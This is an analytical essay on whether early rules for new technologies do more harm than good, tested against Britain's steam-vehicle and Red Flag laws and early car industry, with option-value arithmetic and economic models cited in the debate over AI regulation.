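# Historical analogies for regulating emerging technologies: nuclear power, early automobiles and the costs of premature rules

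## The argument about timing and how to test it

A government that regulates a new technology has to decide when to act as well as what to require. Early rules can stop a harm before it spreads, but the people who write them know little about the technology. Waiting lets them learn from experience, but by then people may have been harmed and whole industries may depend on the technology that needs changing. Economists, lawyers and historians of technology have long argued over this trade-off, often citing two histories. One is Britain's "Red Flag" law of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of self-propelled vehicles on the road. The other is the American regulation of nuclear power, under which the cost of building a reactor rose steeply from the late 1960s. People usually cite both as warnings against acting too soon, and both now figure in the dispute over rules for artificial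 intelligence (AI).

### The claim in four parts

Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives the fullest recent version of the warning in *Law Proofing the Future*. He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson writes that rules made in that mood "may lock in early designs, stifle experimentation, and entrench incumbents". Others give the warning more briefly. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, for example, Howell calls the man with the red flag a classic example, in a version where he walks ahead of motor cars in both Europe and the United States.

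The warning contains four claims about a rule, and each can be false while the others are true:

1. Lawmakers wrote the rule before anyone understood the technology.
2. The rule cost more than it saved.
3. It was hard to repeal.
4. Its burden fell least on those already established.

Strictly, a rule is premature if lawmakers wrote it before they knew enough to fit it to the technology, and if it did more harm than waiting for better knowledge would have. Waiting also does harm, which the comparison has to include. The definition doesn't require that a rule be hard to repeal or that its burden be uneven. Difficulty of repeal affects how long the mistake lasts, and an uneven burden affects who bears the harm.

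Dickinson's argument about ignorance draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central body can collect it. If lawmakers can never gather that knowledge, waiting will not help them, so the premise supports a case against specific rules at any date rather than a warning about premature ones. Dickinson accepts roughly this conclusion and would leave most new technology to general law on negligence, contract and fraud, which courts adapt case by case. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), by contrast, makes an argument about timing in its comments to the White House science office on AI rules. It argues that regulators will gain the knowledge by watching the technology in use and should hold off until they have it.

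The evidence on cost is often weaker than the claims it is meant to support. ICLE writes that the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative" and then cites a think tank's estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost American firms over $1 trillion in ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. As ICLE presents it, the figure covers what firms spend but not the value of whatever the laws protect. It also measures the cost of having many different laws at once, which could arise whether the laws were passed early or late.

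Dickinson's main example on repeal is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s that penalises anyone who exceeds "authorized access" to a computer. Once most office workers used computers, that wording could cover an employee who checked private email against company policy. Appeals courts disagreed for decades over how to read it, and the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading only in 2021. The Act is good evidence that a law can stay on the books while circumstances change, but it is odd evidence against technology-specific rules. Much of the trouble came from broad wording, and broad wording that judges interpret over time is close to what Dickinson recommends.

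Dickinson's argument about established firms draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. This usually works through compliance costs, the money a firm spends to meet a rule, because a large company can spread them over more sales than a small one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

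Most writers on the subject start with David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, and his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

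The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects show only once firms have built it into products, sold them widely and made them part of economic life. This spread reveals the harm, but it also creates the factories, habits and jobs that make the harm hard to remove.

Collingridge meant the dilemma as a problem to work on, and most of his book concerns ways around it, though people who quote it tend to treat it as a law of nature. His key term was "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones and several competing techniques to dependence on one, and he accepted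 that this flexibility sacrifices some economies of scale. Nuclear power was one of his case studies of inflexible technology, with its long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

Statutes, like technologies, become harder to change once they are established, because firms invest to comply with them, officials build careers on administering them, and repeal needs a majority that may never assemble. Regulatory lock-in is the persistence of a rule, or of the design the rule assumes, after the reasons for it have gone. Those who want early rules apply the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, that an entrenched technology is hard to control, to the technology itself, while those who warn against early rules in effect apply it to legislation. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that governments may lock in poor rules if they act early and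 may miss their chance if they act late.

Whether the dilemma holds in a given case is an empirical question. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions three assumptions behind it, about the order of events, who knows what, and who has the power to act. Some harms are obvious from the first day, and some technologies stay easy to control for decades.

### The value of waiting, in numbers

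Economists state the case for delay more exactly. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, in early 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that can delay an investment has a valuable option to decide later, when it knows more, and it gives up that option by investing today. On this view, a regulator who writes a rule today gives up a similar option.

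A small example shows when the option to wait is worth something. Suppose a new machine may be harmful, and if it is, it does 100 units of damage a year for two years. A rule would prevent all the damage but cost 40 units a year in compliance and lost use. At the end of the first year, everyone learns whether the machine is harmful. The regulator can impose the rule now, or wait a year and impose it only if the machine proves harmful.

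With a 30 percent chance of harm, imposing the rule now has an expected cost of 52. This is 40 in the first year plus 12 in the second, when the regulator keeps the rule only if the machine is harmful. Waiting has an expected cost of 42, which is 30 in first-year damage plus the same 12. Waiting is better only because the rule's first-year cost exceeds the expected first-year damage. Learning doesn't affect the comparison, since the second-year costs are equal. When the regulator can reverse everything, it only needs to compare this year's cost of the rule with this year's expected harm.

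If the rule can't be repealed, it costs 80 whatever the truth turns out to be. At 30 percent, waiting was already the better choice, and a permanent rule only widens the gap. At 50 percent, permanence changes the answer. Adopting a repealable rule now would cost 60, which is less than the 70 for waiting, but a permanent rule costs 80, so waiting is better.

If instead the regulator can lift the rule freely but nobody can undo the harm, damage that begins in the first year continues through the second. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the expected loss is then 60 from waiting and 52 from the early rule, so waiting is no longer the better choice.

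| | A rule now is cheaper if the chance of harm exceeds | Cost at 30%: rule now / wait | Cost at 50%: rule now / wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repealable rule, stoppable harm | 40% | 52 / 42 | 60 / 70 |
| Permanent rule, stoppable harm | 57% | 80 / 42 | 80 / 70 |
| Repealable rule, permanent harm | 25% | 52 / 60 | 60 / 100 |
| Permanent rule, permanent harm | 40% | 80 / 60 | 80 / 100 |

When both the rule and the harm are permanent, the threshold is again 40 percent, as it was when neither was permanent. The regulator still learns the truth after a year but can't act on it. "Option value" therefore favours delay only to the extent that rules are harder to reverse than harms, and anyone who invokes it needs evidence on both. Climate economists face the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner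 chooses between cutting emissions now and waiting for a better estimate of warming. Waiting can be the better choice if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is favoured if learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

Legislators can partly choose how hard a rule is to repeal. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recommend sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the example, such a clause turns a permanent rule into a repealable one and lowers the threshold for acting from 57 percent to 40. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will bother, because voters reward visible action more than patient review.

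### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In the best-known formal treatment, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that an economy should be slow to adopt a technology that raises growth in every sector but might prove disastrous. This sounds like the opposite of Rinehart's conclusion because they recommend waiting to use the technology, while he recommends waiting to regulate it. Both arguments rest on the value of keeping a choice open.

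In their model each sector uses an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. There is some chance that the new one is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives at an unpredictable moment, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do. As quiet years pass, society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming, and this happens at the same pace however few sectors have switched. If the new technology suits all sectors equally, a sector should switch once

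N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is this year's gain, the new technology's output N minus the old one's output O. On the right, μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck for good, which equals the old output forgone plus the damage (δ times the new output) minus what the new technology still produces. The growth rates of O and N are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

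Acemoglu and Lensman then assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, an expected wait of 20 years for a disaster if it is, a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot stop using it, and damage of one to five times the sector's output. Under their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage would also grow faster.

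That last result depends heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 percent. The formula multiplies a stuck sector's net damage by 1/(ρ − g_N), which is about 71 in the slower case and 500 in the faster one. The result also requires large damage. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, they find that faster growth justifies more adoption, though still gradual.

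They also find that private firms would move too fast, since firms bear only part of the damage. They propose a tax that differs by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. But the tax in their model adjusts continuously to society's beliefs, and lobbying doesn't affect it. The model therefore leaves out two of the claim's four parts, the difficulty of repeal and the pull of established firms. The paper supports caution about the technology but leaves open whether real legislatures can put that caution into practice well.

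Acemoglu and Lensman list several factors that could change the answer. If rules can prevent misuse directly, faster adoption may be best. Early use might raise the risk, or it might teach people how to use the technology safely. The economist Joshua Gans examines learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because knowledge arrives without anyone using the technology, and compares it with a model in which people discover harm only through use. If society can withdraw the technology later, learning through use favours faster adoption. If it cannot, the answer depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. An optimistic regulator should slow adoption, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn about the harms.

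The same change alters the worked example. If the rule stops all use, a regulator who imposes it at a 50 percent chance of harm learns nothing, faces the same odds a year later and keeps the rule. The cost is then 80 instead of 60, the same as for a permanent rule. A rule can therefore become locked in without lobbying or legislative inertia.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both through use and through the passage of time. They conclude that an adjustable cap on how fast a technology may scale up gives the best guarantee against the worst case when nobody knows which kind of learning applies. Because the cap is a loose rule that applies from the start, it weakens the idea that a regulator must choose between acting and waiting.

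### Incumbent firms and incumbent technologies

The debate often confuses two meanings of "incumbent". An incumbent firm is a company already established in the regulated industry, while an incumbent technology is an older one that a new one would displace, such as horses or coal. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) mentions two stock examples in a single sentence: rules that delayed the early car industry, and pollution rules whose costs large corporations could bear more easily than small ones. Such pollution rules favour incumbent firms. If road rules held back the car, they helped horses and railways and hurt car makers of every size.

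ICLE's comments describe both mechanisms. The first is the fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with a firm's output and so burdens small entrants most. The second is a rule whose wording assumes an older technology, such as the American standard that requires drivers to work a car's brakes by foot. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions from such rules for a self-driving car. The federal road-safety agency spent 15 months on the petition before seeking public comment, and the company withdrew it in 2020 without a decision. Rules of this kind favor cars with human drivers, and in this case they hindered an incumbent firm.

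The two effects therefore need different evidence. Researchers can show that a rule protected incumbent firms by looking at which firms entered or left the industry and how market shares changed, but to show that it protected an incumbent technology, they need to look at how quickly users abandoned that technology. Rising reactor costs, for example, could help coal while ruining the companies that build reactors.

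### What would show that a rule was premature

To show that a rule was premature, a critic first needs a dated account of what the technology could do when lawmakers acted, as distinct from how many people used it. A speed limit of four miles an hour does little harm if the vehicles of the day can barely exceed it, but a great deal if they can safely do thirty. If the limit becomes harmful only because vehicles later improve, the fault lies with whoever failed to repeal it. The account should also record what lawmakers could have known. In the worked example, a regulator who faces a 50 percent chance of harm and can repeal the rule later is right to act at once, even though the machine will turn out to be safe half the time. Someone judging only by the outcome would call those sound decisions mistakes.

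Testing the charge also requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, or with a later or different one. ICLE cites a 2004 law that, by its account, barred federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious accident occurred. It credits this restraint with reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers, but offers no comparison with a country that regulated sooner. Much of that industry carries satellites and cargo, so rules to protect people on board would hardly have affected it.

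To test a rule's effect, historians can compare countries that had the same technology but different rules, or one country before and after a rule changed. Neighbouring countries differ in wealth, roads and fuel prices as well as in law, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from that of other changes in the same years. Using both comparisons together gives stronger evidence, because if a technology spreads faster in one country after repeal while its growth elsewhere doesn't change, the rule is much more likely to be the cause.

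Without such a comparison, people can draw opposite lessons from the same history. Percy and colleagues call the usual examples "always contested". They cite nuclear power as an example of the danger of early rules that were too weak, which gave false comfort until accidents turned the public against the industry.

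## Steam carriages, traction engines and the red flag in Britain, 1831 to 1896

Powered vehicles ran on British roads for more than half a century before the petrol car, and the first rules to hold them back were road tolls. Evans, in *Steam Road Carriages of the 1830s* (1998), lists fourteen inventors or partnerships who seriously tried to build a steam carriage before 1830, hoping to take passengers from stagecoaches.

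### Steam carriages and turnpike tolls

Walter Hancock, a London engineer, came closest to running a regular steam carriage business. Between mid-May and mid-June 1836 his carriage made 42 trips between the City of London and Paddington and 116 between the City and Islington. It carried 2,980 passengers, about 19 a trip, according to a newspaper that the historian John Agnew cites in a 2020 article on the red flag law. In 1833 a court had convicted the driver of a horse-drawn Paddington omnibus of "driving against, and wantonly damaging" Hancock's carriage.

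A House of Commons committee examined steam carriages in 1831 and strongly supported them. It found that they were safe, could average ten miles an hour on ordinary roads, and would become cheaper than horses. It also found that some turnpike trusts, the local bodies that maintained main roads and charged for their use, had set tolls high enough to keep steam carriages off their roads. Between Liverpool and Prescot, a steam carriage would have paid 48 shillings where a loaded stagecoach paid four. The trusts may have feared that heavy machines would break up roads they had a legal duty to repair, and that they would lose income from the tolls on horse traffic that paid for the repairs. The committee wanted the high tolls repealed, but Parliament did not put steam on equal terms with horses for another thirty years.

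By then the steam carriages had long gone. Most writers on the subject blame the tolls, according to *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism*, a business-history paper comparing the costs of steam and horses. The only surviving account of an actual service shows that Sir Charles Dance lost heavily running carriages between Gloucester and Cheltenham in 1831. The paper attributes his losses to gross mismanagement and needless spending on maintenance and labour. It then takes cost estimates from writers of the period, adds the items they left out, and concludes that a well-run company could have operated at about two-thirds of the cost of a stagecoach. If so, the tolls may well have put an end to a viable business.

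That conclusion depends on a hypothetical company. Dance's maintenance bills may have been high because the machines would have kept breaking under any management. The timing of the tolls also weakens the conclusion. T. R. Nicholson, who wrote the most detailed history of these vehicles, found that tolls were punitive around 1831 but eased within a few years, and that many major routes never had punitive tolls. Evans accepts both findings. If tolls had been the main obstacle, someone should have built a lasting service on the routes without them later in the 1830s, when Hancock was showing that passengers would come.

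The carriages had many other problems. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck points out in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that they burned coal and were heavy and hard to manoeuvre. Reports of journeys between London and Marlborough stressed how often the crew had to stop for water. One of Hancock's boilers exploded after a workman wired down the relief valve against orders. The Liverpool and Manchester railway had opened in 1830, and an engine could pull far more on smooth iron rails than on a gravel road. High tolls on some roads made a difficult business worse, but the railway would probably have beaten the steam carriage even without them.

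### The 1861 Act and the daytime bans

Steam returned to the roads in the 1850s as the traction engine, a heavy machine that hauled wagons and powered farm equipment. In 1857 one pulled a train of loaded wagons 85 miles in three days. People worried about damage to the road surface and, even more, about horses, which might rear or bolt when they met a noisy engine, throwing a rider or overturning a carriage.

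Parliament's response, the Locomotive Act of 1861, opened a national market that local rules had restricted. It recognised the engines in law and ended the discriminatory tolls. It set speed limits of ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns, though even the lower limit did not restrict the slowest heavy engines. Section 9 required at least two people to drive an engine, another if it pulled more than two wagons, and two lights at night. According to *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982), the number of road steamers of all kinds then grew faster. Within weeks of the Act, a new company was inviting applications for £30,000 of shares, and its prospectus emphasised the equal tolls.

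Section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861* caused the trouble by allowing a Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, to prohibit or restrict engines in any district where they appeared to be "dangerous or inconvenient to the Public". Inconvenience was an easy standard to meet, and from 1862 opponents of the engines applied for orders in one district after another. The orders usually allowed engines to run only at night, from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning.

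Farmers suffered most because threshing and ploughing engines had to travel from farm to farm. Agnew notes that under a ban, a self-propelled ploughing engine could not even use the road by day to get from one field to the next. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two machines and had farms five miles apart, told the House of Lords that he would have to give up the machines if such hours applied to him. He added that getting an engine into a field in the dark was exceedingly difficult.

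Orders were easy to obtain. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told a delegation in early 1865 that he felt bound to act when competent local people complained and the chief constable confirmed their facts. Agnew describes two cases in which a minority of local people reportedly got an order with the chief constable's support, one of them at Eastry in Kent. The *Leeds Mercury* doubted whether the chief constable in the other case, who objected strongly to the engines, "has ever seen one".

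### How the red flag became law

Engine makers and farmers organised against the bans. Thomas Aveling, a leading manufacturer from Kent, went to meetings and lobbied. In March 1865 three MPs brought in a Bill which Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, lists as regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". The law that people now cite as an attack on a new technology therefore began as an attempt by the technology's users to escape the bans, which were more restrictive.

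The Bill would remove the Home Secretary's power to ban engines. In return, speed limits would fall from ten and five miles an hour to four and two, and every engine would need a crew of three instead of two, with one of them walking ahead to warn riders and drivers. The Bill would also allow engines up to nine feet wide and fourteen tons on the road without special permission, up from seven feet and twelve tons.

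MPs debated the bill in committee on 26 April 1865, and Hansard shows how much they already knew about traction engines. Wykeham Martin, the member for Rochester, reported that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and that horses soon got used to them. Colonel Sykes thought roadside heaps of stones frightened horses more. Grey had earlier said that fatal accidents had occurred and had called the engines "formidable affairs in narrow lanes". But he accepted that farmers had a reasonable complaint about the bans and said he would gladly give up the power to impose them if some other control replaced it.

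Most of the argument was about the man who had to walk in front of the vehicle. The draft put him at least sixty yards ahead. One member wanted a hundred, and another objected that this was too far. The committee voted 90 to 32 to remove the word "less" from "not less than sixty yards", which made sixty yards the maximum instead of the minimum. It then voted 73 to 35 against changing sixty to a hundred. One MP, Warner, argued that the owner's liability for accidents was the real protection, which is close to the general-law approach that Dickinson recommends for new technology today.

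In the Lords, the Earl of Hardwicke said that the Home Secretary had received so many requests for bans that a valuable form of transport "was now almost entirely put a stop to". The Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that the Commons' amendment required a man to be "not more than" sixty yards ahead of the vehicle, so he could walk five yards in front and warn nobody. Carnarvon described the man as signalling with his hand, and Hansard's report of the debate does not mention a flag. The peers sent the Bill to a select committee, and Hansard records that Kinnaird thought its members had been picked to defeat the Bill "by a side-wind". The Act, passed on 5 July 1865, restored the minimum distance of sixty yards and required the man to carry a red flag. The flag requirement seems to have entered the Bill in its last few weeks.

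The bargain only partly held. The 1865 Act repealed the Home Secretary's power to ban engines, along with the old rules on crews and speed, according to the official notes to the *Locomotive Act 1861*. But it also gave towns their own power to restrict engines, which they used at once. By the end of November, Agnew finds, Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent had issued orders. One order let engines move only between three and eight in the morning.

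Whether the Act was premature depends on the vehicle. Parliament had years of experience with traction engines, and four miles an hour was a tolerable limit for a machine that needed three days to cover 85 miles. The extra man was an expense, but engine owners had asked for the Bill knowing its terms, presumably because they preferred running slowly by day to running faster at night. The law did not stop heavy engines from spreading either. Perhaps 8,000 engine-drawn threshing machines were travelling British roads in the 1890s, according to a figure quoted by Foreman-Peck.

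The limit was severe for a light passenger vehicle. The steam carriages of the 1830s had run at more than twice that speed, and the Earl of Caithness told the Lords in the 1865 debate that he had driven an engine 160 miles, from Inverness to John o'Groats, without frightening a single horse. The Act made no exception for machines like his. It covered every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so it also applied to road vehicles not yet invented.

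### Thirteen years to remove a flag

Some lawmakers soon concluded that the flag was a mistake. In 1871 the Earl of Dunmore introduced a Bill to raise the speed limits. Hansard records that the Earl of Morley agreed with him that a man with a red flag was more likely to frighten horses than to protect anyone. Captain Tyler, a Board of Trade official who had reported on the subject, generally favoured the Bill. Hansard's index for the *Locomotives on Roads Bill* lists further Bills on road locomotives in the Commons in 1872, 1873 and 1874, and a select committee reported in 1873. According to Hansard, a speaker was still telling Parliament in 1877 that the flag was a "useless precaution" and that witnesses had said it alarmed horses.

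Parliament finally replaced the red flag rule for England in 1878. The new rule required a person to walk at least twenty yards ahead of the engine and help horses past it when necessary, but it did not mention a flag. A separate Act dealt with Scotland. The speed limits and the requirement for a crew of three remained in force.

This is good evidence of regulatory lock-in, though on a modest scale. The flag lasted thirteen years, even though its critics saw no purpose in it and few people defended it in these debates. Parliament could have quickly dropped a single useless requirement, but the flag's opponents kept proposing to remove it as part of larger reforms that other people had reason to resist. The 1871 Bill, for example, would have brought more and faster engines onto the roads, and Morley wanted Parliament to consider tolls and road damage first.

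### The car arrives under a law for traction engines

The breadth of the 1865 definition began to matter in 1881, when Sir Thomas Parkyns was riding a pedal tricycle fitted with a small steam engine that burned petrol. According to Motorcycle Timeline, an enthusiasts' website, the machine had attracted orders at a trade show before a court fined Parkyns a shilling for riding it at more than walking pace. He appealed on the ground that no such vehicle existed when Parliament wrote the law, and lost. Lord Harris, introducing the government's reform Bill in 1896, said the courts had made it illegal to ride a powered tricycle without three men in attendance, one of them walking in front.

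The Act caused trouble because its wording was too broad, as did the American anti-hacking law of the 1980s. An Act limited to engines above a certain weight would have served its purpose in 1865 without restricting the tricycle.

Karl Benz ran what historians generally accept as the first practical motor car in Germany in 1886, 21 years after the flag rule became law and eight years after it was dropped from the English statute. No English motorist ever had to follow a red flag under the national law, and modern retellings that say otherwise repeat a mistake that even the ministers who reformed the law in 1896 seem to have made. Harris told the Lords that a man had to walk 40 yards ahead with a flag. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Commons, said the man had to be 20 yards ahead, "waving a red flag in his hand".

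Police did enforce the remaining rules against motorists. In January 1896 a Kent constable saw William Arnold pass his cottage in an imported Benz at about eight miles an hour, chased him and caught him half an hour later. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) reprints the details. The constable complained that the carriage should have had three people in charge, one of them walking in front, but he didn't mention a flag. Fines and costs on four charges came to more than £4.

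By this time cars could travel much faster than the law allowed. In a French race of June 1895, cars averaged 11.8 miles an hour over 744 miles, nearly three times the British limit for open country. The previous government had already introduced a reform Bill, and Harris's version reached the Lords in April 1896. According to Hansard, he admitted in the debate that the Local Government Board, the department responsible, had drafted it "in the dark" because nobody in Britain had any experience of light motor vehicles. This was partly because the old rules had left little room for learning through use, so the Board had to look abroad.

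The changes to the weight limit show how uncertain everyone was. Harris proposed two tons, the Lords raised this to four, county councils protested about their roads, and the final Act settled on three. Some members unsuccessfully defended the incumbent technology, the horse. James Daly feared for horse breeding in Ireland, and Charles Tanner repeated a London cab driver's plea that MPs not vote for "those blessed autos". Hansard records the former minister A. J. Mundella urging members to leave speeds and wheel widths to regulations that officials could change as the invention developed. The Commons then gave the Bill its second reading without a vote.

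The Act mostly followed that advice. It exempted vehicles under three tons from the old locomotive laws and treated them as ordinary carriages, provided that they gave off no visible vapour (vLex, *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*). It required lights and a bell. It also set a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour and let the Local Government Board lower it, which the Board did, to 12. The Board could also make and change most other rules without going back to Parliament.

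| | Speed limit (country / town) | Minimum crew | Person walking in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 Act | 10 / 5 mph | 2 | None |
| 1865 Act | 4 / 2 mph | 3 | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 Act (England) | 4 / 2 mph | 3 | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| 1896 Act (vehicles under three tons) | 14 mph, or lower by regulation | None | None |

The speed limit was the one important number that Parliament fixed in the statute, and cars soon exceeded it. French racing cars averaged 14.3 miles an hour in September 1896, a few weeks before the Act came into force, and 30.8 by March 1900. Race speeds are a poor guide to what is safe on ordinary roads, but Parliament raised the limit to 20 miles an hour in 1903.

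The 1896 Act exempted only light vehicles from the Red Flag law, though people often say it repealed the law. For the machines that Parliament had in mind in 1865, the speed limits remained in force for decades after the flag requirement ended. vLex's *Cooper v Hawkins* records that a man was prosecuted under the 1865 Act for driving a steam locomotive through Aldershot at more than two miles an hour in February 1903. He avoided liability because the engine belonged to the Crown. In 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* was still advising employers to post the limits of four and two miles an hour for their drivers.

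### Did the law delay the British car industry?

Britain's car industry started roughly five years after France's. Nicholson writes in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93* that around 1890 cars were running in unprecedented numbers in France and Germany, and the French were beginning to build an industry. The first British manufacturing group, Harry Lawson's British Motor Syndicate, dates from November 1895. Historians disagree about how much of the delay to blame on the law.

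Foreman-Peck has argued in two papers that the law mattered. In the first, from the mid-1990s, he writes that until 1896 "the incentive to invent in Britain was markedly reduced". He explains that businessmen looking for a new product will not usually consider a market that the law has all but closed, unless it is already obvious that customers are there. By the time customers elsewhere have made it obvious by buying, foreign firms have the lead. He also observes that Parliament changed the law quickly once people pressed for it. On this account the law was fairly easy to reform, and the damage came from the long period in which hardly anyone had a reason to ask for reform. Potential car makers could not lobby for an industry they had not yet thought of, whereas the traction-engine owners of 1865 already had machines standing idle.

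In a later paper, *An American and European Technological Difference* (2019), Foreman-Peck makes the stronger claim that safety legislation "repressed" the early British industry and that patents did so afterwards, leaving much of the market to French imports. He also counts the rules on storing petroleum as an obstacle. The paper's evidence is thin, however. For the effect of the road laws, he relies on a 1946 history of the industry published by the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a trade association with an interest in blaming past regulation. In a note, he acknowledges that historians are divided and cites S. B. Saul's 1962 study of the industry as a dissenting view.

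Those who think the law unimportant point to British engineering. Britain had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, so it had less reason than other countries to develop engines that ran on gas or oil. Its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of early car making. The people who did make cars valued individual craftsmanship and technical quality more than production methods or what buyers wanted.

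The two sides partly explain different things. A preference for craftsmanship may account for low output in 1905, but it doesn't explain why companies appeared so suddenly in the winter of 1895. The law explains that better. Lawson registered his syndicate after one government had introduced a reform Bill and before the next one passed it, which suggests he expected the roads to open. But cars had just become good enough to sell, and a promoter might have moved at the same moment under any law. Cheap coal helps to explain why a German rather than a Briton built the first petrol car, but it can't explain the absence of light steam vehicles, at which British engineers should have excelled. The fine on Parkyns's tricycle is some evidence that the law held these back, although a single prosecution doesn't show much. Foreman-Peck himself says that light steam cars had to wait for liquid fuel,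 better metals and rubber tyres, which came together only late in the century, so there may have been little for the law to suppress before about 1885.

Patents complicate any comparison between the years before and after 1896. Chaplin had told the Commons that foreigners held the chief patents for motor vehicles. Lawson, a company promoter, set out to buy the British rights to them, including Daimler's, and charge other manufacturers to use them. He founded the Daimler Motor Company in January 1896 as his first manufacturing business. Herbert Austin, then at the Wolseley company, abandoned an early car design because of a Lawson patent. Foreman-Peck thinks these claims held back British production more than the Selden patent did in America. The threat of charges lasted until 1901, so slow growth in the first five years after Parliament opened the roads can't be attributed only to the after-effects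 of the old law.

### What comparisons between countries can show

Foreman-Peck's best evidence is a count of the firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904, by country and type of engine.

| Firms entering, 1895–1904 | Internal combustion | Steam | Electric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 426 | 133 | 71 | 630 |
| Britain | 294 | 20 | 20 | 334 |
| France | 292 | 9 | 21 | 322 |
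| Germany | 80 | 2 | 12 | 94 |

Britain comes out slightly ahead of France, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law did lasting damage to British enterprise. The number of new British petrol-car makers peaked at 92 in 1901, the same year that entry peaked in France and Germany. If the old law had made British businessmen several years slower to try making cars, the British peak should have come later. The shared date also makes it unlikely that the end of Lawson's claims in 1901 caused the British peak by itself.

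But nearly all of this period falls after the reform. The count can show how quickly British firms entered once they were allowed to, but it provides almost no evidence of how many would have existed in 1890 under a different law. It also treats a workshop that built three cars the same as a factory. A country can have many car makers because its industry is thriving or because no firm has yet outcompeted the others. France made about 5,800 cars in 1900 and about 16,900 in 1904. There are no comparable production figures for Britain, though Foreman-Peck notes that many of the cars on British roads were French.

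Germany is the hardest case to explain for anyone who blames British law for Britain's slow start in motoring. Daimler and Benz pioneered the car there in the mid-1880s, yet Foreman-Peck describes the country as hostile to it. Officials considered the railways sufficient. Steam vehicles required annual safety checks that were prohibitively expensive, and the city council in Mainz refused to let a company run motor cabs. In 1900 Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles. Benz nevertheless employed 800 people in Mannheim and built about 600 cars a year, more than the leading American maker of petrol cars, because he could sell to the rest of Europe, above all France.

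This suggests that restrictive rules at home need not prevent invention when a neighbouring market is open. British engineers could have sold to the French too. The German evidence is limited, though, because most of the restrictions Foreman-Peck describes date from the 1890s or later, after the invention. His earlier paper says that the German states began to pass special laws for cars only in the 1890s, and that Bavaria's rules of 1902 were mild for any vehicle under four tons. Benz may have had more freedom in 1886 than a British inventor. Germany had the inventors but only 94 new makers in ten years. Its case shows fairly well that a technology can be invented in one place and its market built in another, and that road rules seem to matter more for building the market.

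French law was one of several reasons why France had a stronger market for cars than Britain. French officials disliked road racing but didn't stop manufacturers from testing cars on the road. When the Prefect of Paris tried to prevent the race to Amsterdam in 1898, the organisers started it early. The races publicly tested which designs worked, and British makers could not hold anything similar under a speed limit of four miles an hour. France also had excellent roads, which a centralised state had built for control and defence, and its makers could export to Britain without paying a tariff. Foreman-Peck gives both the roads and the absence of legal prohibitions as reasons why demand for cars was stronger in France than anywhere else around 1900. Separating the effects of roads and law would require a third country to compare, with French roads and British law or the reverse.

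In the 2019 paper, Foreman-Peck took 42 cars that finished a 650-mile British trial in 1902 and estimated how far each one's price was above the lowest on the market for its power, number of cylinders and fuel consumption. Of the three best bargains, one was a Wolseley and one a Brooke, both British. All three Daimlers were in the most expensive third. Foreman-Peck uses these estimates for a different purpose, and the sample is small and leaves out every car that broke down. But the results suggest that six years after the Act some British firms could already match the French on value, and that the old law had not put them permanently behind.

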